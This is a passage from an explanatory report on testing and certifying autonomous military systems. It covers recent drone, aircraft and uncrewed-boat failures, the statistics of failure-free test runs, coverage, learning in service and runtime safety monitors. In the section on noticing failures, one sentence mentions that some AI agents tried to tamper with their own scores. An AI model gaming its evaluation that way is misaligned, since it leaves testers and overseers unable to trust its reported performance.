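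The autopilot is part of the flight software, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains, so the inquiry did not blame the AI pilot. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes the autopilot as a new, high-performance design for this prototype. The crash shows that testers cannot concentrate on the learned component and assume the rest works, because even an AI pilot that always chooses the right manoeuvre depends on an autopilot that uses the correct aircraft weight.

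General Atomics did not say in its statement whether the autopilot had received wrong data or had miscalculated from correct data. A wrong formula would need correcting only once, but wrong data would require a check before every flight, because an aircraft's weight changes with its fuel and weapons. The company reviewed the crash jointly with the Air Force, so the inquiry was less independent than the one into the Uber crash.

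The programme has moved quickly since then. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first fully autonomous flight weeks after the Air Force announced it wanted 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). In October the Air Force announced that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert.

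The missile's target was digital. This is a sensible first step because testers can check that a missile leaves the bay cleanly without putting another aircraft at risk. But a test against a digital target cannot show whether the drone and its operator would have identified a real aircraft correctly. Identification failed in 2003, when Patriot crews shot down friendly jets.

### Drone boats off California

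The US Navy had two accidents with autonomous boats in the summer of 2025. On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the unmanned vessel had received "an inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a person.

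In July, a drone boat stalled during a test of the Pentagon's leading models. While officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and TRT World carried the Reuters report. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat by its appearance as a Saronic Corsair, and the other as a BlackSea Technologies GARC.

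A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This account comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. If the account is right, the faults lay partly in how different companies' products worked together, and a company testing only its own product could easily have missed them.

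The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. Reuters learned this from two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The pause shows that officials had concerns, but not that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

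The collision involved at least two failures, since one boat stopped when it should not have and the other did not avoid it. Repairing the first boat's software would not fix the second failure, and the moving boat could still hit another stationary object, such as a fishing boat. A useful inquiry would establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the obstacle, detected it but did not respond, or was following a command that overrode its autonomous navigation.

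After the June accident, the Navy held a safety stand-down and added procedures. The military's ranking of safety remedies puts procedures last. Disconnecting the engine before a tow would remove the hazard, because no command could then start the boat.

### Anduril's test failures

Anduril makes autonomous weapons and Lattice, software that controls many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal and Reuters each reported on its failures in testing.

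The Journal's main case, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, was a Navy exercise in May 2025. As the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. Crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

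Idling is a common response to a fault, because a machine that stops usually does less harm than one that keeps going. But at sea, a boat without power drifts and other vessels can hit it, as the July collision showed. Designers need to work out what counts as a safe stop in each place a system will operate.

The Navy said its personnel had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors disagreed in a follow-up report. They complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately.

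Other cases had different causes. The Journal reported mechanical damage to the engine of Anduril's uncrewed fighter, Fury, before a planned test flight, and The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* attributes the damage to a nail. An interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. A Ghost X helicopter drone spun out of control near soldiers during an exercise in Germany, and Anduril attributed this to a rotor malfunction, according to Mid Bay News.

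Reuters reported that two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that November. One fell 8,000 feet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, and the other went into a spiral, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Either a jammed control surface or a bad software command could cause such a dive, so a description of the fall does not show which kind of fault caused it.

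Anduril wrote in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot", and described failure as an essential part of development. According to LexisNexis, its spokesperson called the incidents Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She added that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but DroneXL notes that she gave no success rate.

### Heat, batteries and radio links in the Mojave

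From 20 to 29 July 2026 the US Army held Project Convergence-Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations against a US regiment that played the enemy. The temperature reached 50.5 °C.

The Wall Street Journal's account of the exercise, which Minval summarises in Russian, describes equipment failing in the heat. Servers overheated, batteries ran down and would not recharge, and soldiers wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in iced water. An Anduril drone had to land early because it was too hot. Wind carried other drones behind rocky peaks, where their operators lost contact with them. Soldiers flew drones for no more than half their maximum endurance, to save the batteries and avoid losing the aircraft.

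These faults are serious for an army that may have to fight in a desert, but autonomy did not cause them, since a drone under complete remote control would also have overheated. The Journal found that the drones were not fully autonomous and that AI gave their operators no help, so the exercise could reveal little about how an autonomous drone would choose its actions.

Physical faults can still lead to bad decisions. A processor that slows down to avoid overheating may analyse fewer camera images each second and detect an obstacle later. A hill that blocks the radio signal triggers a drone's lost-link routine, which caused the patrol drone's problem in the hazard analysis. Testers therefore need a record of temperature, battery charge and radio signal alongside each decision, or they may blame the wrong part.

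The reported failures of 2025 and 2026 had a wide mixture of causes:

| Failure | Reported cause | Part played by autonomy software |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Rotor malfunction | None, on Anduril's account |
| Idled boats, May 2025 | Boats rejected their inputs | Probably central; sailors wanted the configuration corrected |
| Capsized support boat, June 2025 | Unintended command started the engine | Possible; one source cites software and human error |
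| Drone-boat collision, July 2025 | Software failure, poor communication between systems, human error | Probable |
| Fury engine damage, August 2025 | A nail | None |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | Autopilot miscalculation | Flight software at fault; mission software not blamed |
| Drones in the Mojave, July 2026 | Heat, batteries, wind and lost radio links | Little autonomy in use |

Some equipment did well in the Mojave. A Shadow drone kept its radio link while the opposing force tried to disrupt it. According to the Journal, AI tools greatly sped up intelligence analysis and target selection. A tester would also want to know how many of the selected targets were decoys or friendly units, since faster selection is not necessarily accurate.

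### What ordinary users add

Test pilots and engineers know how a system is supposed to work and may avoid its weak points without thinking about it. Operational tests involve ordinary users because they lack this knowledge, press buttons in an unexpected order, misread displays and work when tired.

Soldiers' improvisations can also expose a missing requirement. Soldiers who cool an antenna with wet T-shirts have shown that it needs better cooling, and those who land a drone at half its endurance have shown that they do not trust the battery figures. A developmental test that recorded only whether each drone completed its flight would have counted those short flights as successes.

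The Air Force has begun to involve such users early. While the YFQ-42A was grounded in April 2026, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit flew the YFQ-44A several times from Edwards Air Force Base. They were neither engineers nor test pilots, and the Air Force wanted them to refine procedures for deploying and maintaining the drone in wartime.

Exercises can also include a live opponent, whose actions engineers cannot script. Brigadier Karen Peek, a British commander at Fort Irwin, said that a trained enemy free to act as it liked made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation. Colonel Jim Howard, another British officer, said that heavy jamming had helped commanders learn the limits of new systems and find ways to work without communications.

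DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* describes the exercise as an experiment in which soldiers gave the companies immediate feedback. That helps the companies improve their products, but if engineers adjust a system halfway through, the later results apply to a different version. Unlike an exercise of this kind, an operational test of a weapon ready for service needs a fixed version, missions chosen in advance, a record of every outcome and no help that would be missing in battle. US law generally bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major programme unless they would do the same job in combat.

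Even in an exercise, friendly forces play the enemy. Safety rules keep aircraft apart, nobody fires live weapons at the crews, and the opposing force uses only the jammers and tactics its own side knows about. A good result is evidence of how soldiers supervise a machine under the pressure of an exercise, and they may supervise it less carefully when someone is shooting at them.

### Useful failures and premature systems

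Developers argue that a test programme with no failures is too cautious. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said after the YFQ-42A crash that the programme "was and is set up to learn", even from "failing forward". War on the Rocks adds that if every disclosed fault leads to calls to stop development, developers will disclose fewer of them. Testers elsewhere would then have fewer accidents to learn from.

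Critics reply that companies are presenting immature systems as ready. Reuters interviewed more than a dozen people for a report that, as quoted by Semafor, concluded that some of Anduril's drones had performed worse in tests and combat than the company's claims suggested. Ukrainian troops had found that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled against Russian jamming. These critics argue that a company should find such faults before it sells the product.

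The two sides disagree less than it appears. Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter that is critical of Anduril's growth and incentives, also accepts that "Test failures aren't disqualifying". Whether a particular failure was useful or a sign of haste depends on facts that an outsider could check if programmes published them:

| Question | Answer that suggests useful testing | Answer that suggests haste |
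|---|---|---|
| What were the conditions? | Close to a limit that testers were exploring | Routine, such as launching or towing |
| Had testers prepared for the failure? | They had predicted it and kept people clear | It surprised them and put someone in danger |
| Did the fault return? | A repeat of the test confirmed the repair | The same fault appeared again |
| Were purchases waiting for the result? | Yes | The buyer had already ordered large numbers |
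| How did the failure rate change? | It fell in tests of equal difficulty | It stayed level or rose |

The X-62A flights fit the second column well, because the Test Pilot School planned for agent misbehaviour and the safety system did not depend on the agents. The YFQ-42A crash fits it only partly. Nobody was in danger and the programme found a cause within weeks, but the aircraft failed just after take-off, a phase of every flight, and several aircraft of the type had already come off a low-rate production line.

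The drone boat failures look more like the result of haste. The boats failed while crews were launching and towing them, and a support boat's captain ended up in the water. Meanwhile, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. BlackSea boats were involved in both the June and July accidents, but one started its engine under tow and the other ran into a stalled boat, so the reports do not show a recurring fault. Together with the idled boats in May, the accidents suggest a weakness in how the Navy prepared its trials.

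Anduril's record is harder to judge. The company says it tests its systems at their limits, which might explain the Altius crashes but not why boats idled when the Navy tried to launch them. Mid Bay News reports that the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $50 million for further Altius testing and training on the same day the failures became public. The contract could support either a critical or a favourable view of the drone, since it pays for more testing but also keeps the drone in the programme.

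Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army chief of staff, defended the Mojave exercise as a chance to check companies' claims, according to Sky News Arabia. His argument is persuasive if the Army declines to buy what failed. The exercise would have been much less useful if the Army had already decided what to buy.

The failure rate is the most informative of these facts and the one that outsiders can least often calculate. Two crashes in 400 flights would lead to a very different conclusion about the Altius than two crashes in 20. Anduril's figure of 2,000 hours combines tests with demonstrations and deployments, which may have been much easier than the tests. A rising failure rate could be good news if the tests were becoming harder. A buyer therefore needs the number of attempts and failures for each kind of mission.

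## How many tests are enough

A perfect test record does not rule out future failures. A supply truck that fails on one mission in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 test missions without a failure. Testers can calculate how many missions in a row a system must complete without failure to rule out a given failure rate with reasonable confidence.

### The rule for failure-free tests

Suppose the truck fails on each mission with probability *p*. It then completes *n* missions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most *p*, testers need a run of successes so long that a truck with exactly that failure probability would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

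(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 failure in 100, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so testers need 299 missions without a failure. For 1 in 1,000 they need 2,995. When *p* is small the answer is close to 3/*p*, so showing that a drone fails at most once in 100,000 flight hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours. Ten drones each flying ten hours a day would need more than eight years to complete them.

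If testers allow one failure, a truck at the limit can pass in two ways, with no failures or with exactly one. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05, and the number of missions for a limit of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. The number also depends on how much confidence the testers want:

| Confidence that the truck fails at most once in 1,000 missions | Missions with no failures | Missions with one failure |
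|---|---|---|
| 50% | 693 | About 1,700 |
| 95% | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
| 99% | 4,603 | About 6,600 |

Testers have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If they plan 2,995 missions, see one failure and then extend the trial to 4,700, a truck that just meets the limit of one failure in 1,000 missions has nearly an 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%. A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A truck that averages one failure in 10,000 missions is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

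For rare, fatal failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) conclude that self-driving cars might need billions of miles of test-driving to demonstrate their safety. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

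Aircraft software often has to meet an even stricter standard. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system at that limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest". These levels can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. An army could reasonably test whether a truck completes 999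 missions in 1,000, but not whether a weapon will attack the wrong target less than once in ten million engagements.

### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the tests are independent, the test conditions occur as often as they do in real use, and the system does not change. All three assumptions can fail when a learned system faces an enemy.

Suppose testers run 3,000 missions on ten roads, 300 on each. A truck that handles a road correctly once will probably do so again, so later missions on that road add less information than earlier ones. If the correlation between results on the same road is only 0.1, the 3,000 missions provide about as much information as 97 independent ones. Failures in war may not be independent either, because an enemy who discovers a pattern that stops one truck can use it against every truck with the same neural network.

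An enemy can also change how often each condition occurs. Suppose false road markings confuse the truck half the time, but it meets them on only one peacetime mission in 1,000. They then cause one failure in 2,000 missions, and the truck may correctly pass a test that allows one failure in 1,000. If the enemy paints false markings along the route of every fifth mission, the markings cause failures on 10% of missions, 200 times the peacetime rate. The truck has not changed, but the test measured its performance on roads where false markings were rare.

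Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be identical, not just similar, to the mix in the test record. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. If a customer's equipment occasionally sends the combination of inputs that triggers this mode, the software will fail despite a long, clean record elsewhere.

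Their rule is stricter than necessary, because testers can calculate the most that a small difference between test and field conditions could raise the failure rate. Suppose the truck fails at most once in 1,000 familiar missions, and 1% of its future missions are unfamiliar. Even if it fails on all the unfamiliar ones, its overall failure rate is at most about 1.1%. But that is 11 times the limit for familiar missions, so even a small share of new conditions could make the failure rate much higher than thousands of successful tests suggested.

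Hidden dependencies make it hard to know which conditions are unfamiliar. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Any number of tests without a jammer would have missed the dependency.

Testers also have to notice every failure. If they notice only half, 2,995 missions with no observed failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. Software agents that tamper with their own scores, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do, would make this problem worse.

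### After a software update

As in the X-62A flights, an update can leave testers with results that apply only to an earlier version of the system. Porter and colleagues note that a new module may connect to only one other part of a system but affect everything downstream. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour even more widely, because training it on floodwater may alter weights that it also uses to recognise pedestrians.

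Engineers do regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything. Porter and colleagues recommend more of it where the risks are higher and where the system's behaviour depends on delicate interactions between its parts. They see no clear way to do it thoroughly, cheaply and quickly.

Engineers can keep some earlier evidence if they can show that the update does not affect it. If a new map display runs on a separate computer that cannot send commands to the brakes, the braking tests still count. Engineers have to check that the separation is real, since the display might still drain power from the brake controller.

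Testers can also replay the recorded sensor data from all 2,995 missions through the new software and compare its commands with the old ones. If the commands match throughout, the new version would have completed the same missions, and the old record applies to it. If a command differs, the recording can't be used from that point on, because the truck would have moved somewhere else and its sensors would have detected different things. Testers then have to repeat the mission in a simulator or on the road. Engineers must also not have trained the new version on these recordings, because it could have learned the right commands for these missions without improving on others.

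The Department of Defense guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new results. Testers could, for example, count each old mission as a fifth of a new one. The 2,995 old missions would then be worth 599 new ones, leaving 2,396 to run. The fraction is a judgement about how much the update changed, and a test team under pressure to finish has a reason to choose a larger one.

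### Coverage and designed experiments

A failure rate is an average over missions, so a low rate does not show that testers have tried every important situation. Coverage is the range of conditions in which testers understand how the system behaves. Suppose ten conditions affect the truck, such as light, rain and road surface, and each has three levels, such as tarmac, gravel and mud. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. At half an hour each, testing them all would take more than three years of continuous running. Even 2,995 missions could include at most about 5% of them. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that a real autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations.

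A designed experiment varies many conditions at once according to a plan. A standard plan for ten conditions with three levels each needs only 27 runs, and each level of each condition appears in nine of them. Testers can compare the nine runs on mud with the nine on tarmac because both groups have the same balance of light, rain and every other condition. Changing one condition at a time would take 21 runs, but each comparison would rest on a single pair of runs.

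The 27-run plan assumes that the conditions act mostly separately. If mud causes trouble only at night, the average over all nine mud runs will understate the problem. The plan can also make the joint effect of two conditions look like the effect of a third. Wojton and Porter therefore recommend a sequence of experiments. Early ones identify which conditions matter, later ones examine how those interact, and the last ones check the resulting model. According to Porter and colleagues, the early stage is still difficult to adapt to conditions that are categories, such as types of vehicle, rather than quantities.

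A pairwise covering array is a shorter plan designed to find failures rather than measure effects. It includes every combination of levels for every pair of conditions at least once. Ten conditions with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations, which makes 405 in total. Each run covers 45 of these, and 15 well-chosen runs can cover them all.

Covering arrays of this kind are designed to find failures caused by one or two conditions. If the truck fails only in rain, at dusk and on gravel, the 15 runs may miss it, because they can include at most 1,800 of the 3,240 possible combinations of three conditions, and less than a fifth of the combinations of four. Even when a run includes the dangerous combination, the truck may succeed by luck. Neither kind of plan can vary a condthat testers left out, such as the angle of a tank's gun barrel.

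Testers need both coverage and an estimate of the failure rate, and usually cannot get them from the same runs. The 15 runs include rare combinations more often than real missions do, so, like unweighted simulation results, they cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in service. Even if they did represent real missions, 15 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the truck fails on less than about 18% of missions.

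### Why learning in service is hard to test

Some planners want systems that keep learning in service so they can adapt to an enemy's new tactics. Wojton and Porter doubt that one machine could collect enough experience to do this. By their comparison, the Air Force's entire planned fleet of F-35A fighters, flying its planned hours, would need 200 years to gather as much data as OpenAI Five trained on. OpenAI Five is a group of agents that beat world champions at the video game Dota 2. Porter and colleagues estimate that the agents needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level of skill that takes a person about 10,000 hours.

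OpenAI's agents got through those years by playing many games at once, faster than real time, but an aircraft in service gains experience only in real time. People also adapted to the agents much faster than a machine could respond through such training. Wojton and Porter note that one human team found a counter-strategy within a single game, and that some members of the public may have found one within three to 20 hours of play.

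The comparison exaggerates how hard some kinds of learning are. OpenAI's agents started with no skill, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient methods available in 2020 would have needed a half or a third of the data. A trained system can adjust to new conditions with much less data, as the racing drone did when researchers corrected its simulator with data from real flights. The figures are good evidence that a single aircraft will not discover complex new tactics by trial and error during a war, but they do not rule out smaller adjustments.

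Even small adjustments create a testing problem because, as Wojton and Porter put it, "Online learning is really just online change." A truck that changed itself every week would need 2,995 failure-free missions a week, or 428 a day, to keep its certificate up to date. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, including ground it could safely cross. The guidebook also warns that a system may lose its ability to handle rare but important situations as it learns from common ones.

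Porter and colleagues recommend that the department not pursue systems that learn in service for now. They recommend instead that systems record new experiences so that engineers can periodically retrain them, test the result and send it to the whole fleet. If a programme still chooses learning in service, Porter and colleagues, like Wojton and Porter, suggest checks at three levels, modelled on military maintenance. Troops would run simple tests of critical decisions, visiting experts would examine particular components less often, and the programme would formally test updates for the whole fleet. The troops' tests could detect gross faults, but not a change from one failure in 1,000 missions to one in 500.

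### Certification task by task

In task-based certification, officials approve a system only for tasks it has shown it can do. They might allow the truck to join daytime convoys on closed roads in January and add night driving in June. The Department of Defense guidebook says this method is gaining prominence, although realistic scenarios take time to prepare and judgements of complex decisions can be subjective.

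The method makes coverage much easier. If approval fixes six of the truck's ten conditions, only 3^4 = 81 combinations remain, and testers can try all of them. But the method does not reduce the number of missions needed to establish a failure rate. If five tasks each have a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000, each task needs 2,995 failure-free missions, for a total of 14,975. Testing tasks separately can also miss failures that occur when the truck switches between them.

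Armies certify soldiers in a similar way, but Porter and colleagues warn against making machine tests as short as human ones. A driving examiner can give a 16-year-old a short test because the candidate has already spent years using the eyesight, coordination and sense of danger that driving requires. A machine may lack any of these, so its testers have to check for them too.

### Gradual release

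Some tasks are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate reliably. For these, Porter and colleagues propose gradual release, modelled on the training of doctors. A hospital lets a junior doctor carry out low-risk procedures under supervision, and asks what the doctor would do in riskier cases. As the doctor proves competent, the hospital reduces supervision and allows riskier work.

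An autonomous fighter could have all its abilities from the start but be permitted only to fly reconnaissance. On those flights it would record "shadow" decisions, such as when it would have jammed an enemy radar if permitted. If reviewers agreed with enough of these decisions, the fighter could be allowed to jam radars with a person approving each attack, and later to do so alone.

Gradual release can provide far more experience under realistic conditions than a test range can. If 100 trucks each complete one supervised mission a day, they reach 2,995 missions within a month. Testers have to count a mission as failed whenever the supervisor prevented a failure. Otherwise, the record will reflect the combined performance of the truck and its supervisor, as Uber's record in Tempe did.

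Shadow decisions are weaker evidence. They show what the fighter would have chosen but not what would have happened next, because the enemy never had to respond to the jamming. Reviewers may also disagree about which choices were right. A reconnaissance aircraft may avoid the air defences that an attacking aircraft has to face, so its record may leave out the most dangerous situations. Gradual release can show that a system is ready for a slightly harder task under supervision, but each step carries some risk that earlier steps could not measure.

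### Performance growth curves

A programme that keeps fixing faults can plot its failure rate over time and extend the curve to forecast when the system will be good enough. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests such curves for major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. The curves can show that a programme is falling behind, but the guidebook warns that most of the models used to produce them leave out changes in the environment.

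Butler and Finelli show how unreliable a long forecast can be. In an earlier experiment, engineers had removed six bugs from a program one at a time:

| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

Butler and Finelli fitted a curve in which each bug fix cuts the failure probability by about three-quarters. At that rate, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would almost never fail.

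Even this forecast looks optimistic. The last three fixes cut the failure probability by 19%, 44% and 35%, well short of three-quarters. The curve holds only if later fixes are as effective as the early ones, which removed the most frequent faults. A learned system is even harder to forecast, because retraining may repair one behaviour but damage another, so its failure rate can rise.

A growth curve can help a manager decide whether to keep funding a programme or when to schedule the next trial. Testers cannot use it to certify the final version, because most of its data come from earlier versions that failed more often. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the final version, they still have to run it through 2,995 missions without a failure.

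## Runtime monitors and human supervisors

A truck that has completed 2,995 missions without a failure may still fail on the next one, and no affordable test programme can rule out much rarer failures. Defence programmes therefore add two safeguards that work during the mission: a monitor, which is software that overrides the main controller when danger is close, and a human supervisor who can step in.

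### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance splits control between two controllers. The main controller carries out the mission and may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The backup controller performs a much simpler task, such as braking or levelling the wings, and engineers verify it thoroughly. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state and switches control to the backup before the main controller can take the vehicle past a safety limit.

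The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the usual solution, the Simplex architecture, in which engineers define a "recovery region", the set of states from which the backup can always regain control and stay safe. The monitor must switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves that region.

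As on the X-62A, engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating the safety proof, because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup. They still have to test whether the new version does its job. If the monitor stops a truck at every junction, the truck is safe but cannot complete its deliveries. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

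### The stopping distance of a boat

Suppose an uncrewed boat must not cross a line of buoys around a swimming area. Its monitor orders a full stop when the boat comes within its stopping distance of the line. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the boat starts to slow and a deceleration *a* after that, the distance is:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The boat travels at 20 metres per second and the delay is 0.5 seconds. Engineers measured the braking in calm water, but rough water halves it:

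| | Calm water | Rough water |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 metres per second squared | 1 metre per second squared |
| Distance covered during the delay | 10 metres | 10 metres |
| Distance covered while braking | 100 metres | 200 metres |
| Total | 110 metres | 210 metres |

A monitor that uses the calm-water figure triggers the stop 110 metres from the line. In rough water this is 100 metres too late, and the boat crosses the line at about 14 metres per second. This can happen even if the monitor's code has no errors and the proof behind it is correct for the boat the engineers modelled. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

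Engineers have three remedies, all of which depend on somebody knowing that waves affect braking. They could assume the worse braking at all times, but the boat would then stop 100 metres earlier than necessary on every calm day. They could have the boat measure its own braking during the mission and update the figure. Or they could limit its speed in rough water to 14 metres per second, at which it can stop in 105 metres.

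### Simulating the escape

A single formula is enough for a boat that brakes in a straight line, but a fighter can approach several limits at once. The monitor in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, which a human pilot tested on the X-62A, therefore simulates what would happen if the backup took over immediately. It calculates:

*h*<sub>I</sub> = the smaller of (the smallest margin to any limit during the next *T* seconds) and (the margin by which the aircraft ends in a state that the backup can hold indefinitely)

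Level flight well above the ground is one such state. If *h*<sub>I</sub> is zero or more, the aircraft can still reach safety. When the boat is 150 metres from the buoys in calm water, its simulated stop ends 40 metres short of the line, so the smallest margin on the way is 40 metres.

The X-62A's monitor also avoids an abrupt switch by blending the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's weight ranges from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control) and rises as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region. This lets a pilot fly close to a limit without a standard escape manoeuvre taking over each time. The flights covered limits on acceleration, height and area, separately and in combination. The method does not depend on who issues the commands, but a neural network can change its commands faster than a human can move a stick, so flights with a human pilot are only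 indirect evidence about AI agents.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement for a verified backup. Before the vehicle carries out a new command, the backup proposes a sequence of commands to follow it, and the monitor checks the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it as the current escape plan. If not, the vehicle rejects the new command and follows the last plan that passed. In the paper's case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The check still relies on a model of how the aircraft moves, so an error like the one in the boat's braking figure would defeat it.

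The Department of Defense guidebook describes finding the boundary of safe conditions, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge. The boat's boundary depends on its speed and load, the wave height, the current, and any nearby vessels. The monitor also needs verification, and it uses computing power that the main controller may need.

A safeguard can also cause an accident. Wojton and Porter cite the two Boeing 737 Max 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019 as a lesson in insufficient redundancy. The aircraft's software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the oncoming air. When the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died. A monitor therefore needs a way to detect that its own sensors have failed, preferably by comparing their readings with those from sensors of a different kind.

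### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best record of an automatic safeguard in military service comes from fighters with human pilots. Pilots who lose consciousness, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. In late 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict a collision. At the last moment it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

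Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and his instructor, who could see the dive from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, the aircraft's automatic recovery system took control and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the danger and knew the remedy, but he could intervene only by radio, and the pilot was unconscious.

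Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, and the lower one is probably older. Both organisations helped develop the system, but the individual rescues are still strong evidence that it works, because it is hard to explain how else an aircraft with an unconscious pilot could recover from a dive.

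The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of such deaths is less well supported. Combined with Weber's figure, it implies that the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. An outsider checking the claim against service records would need to know how many equipped aircraft still hit the ground, which a count of rescues does not show.

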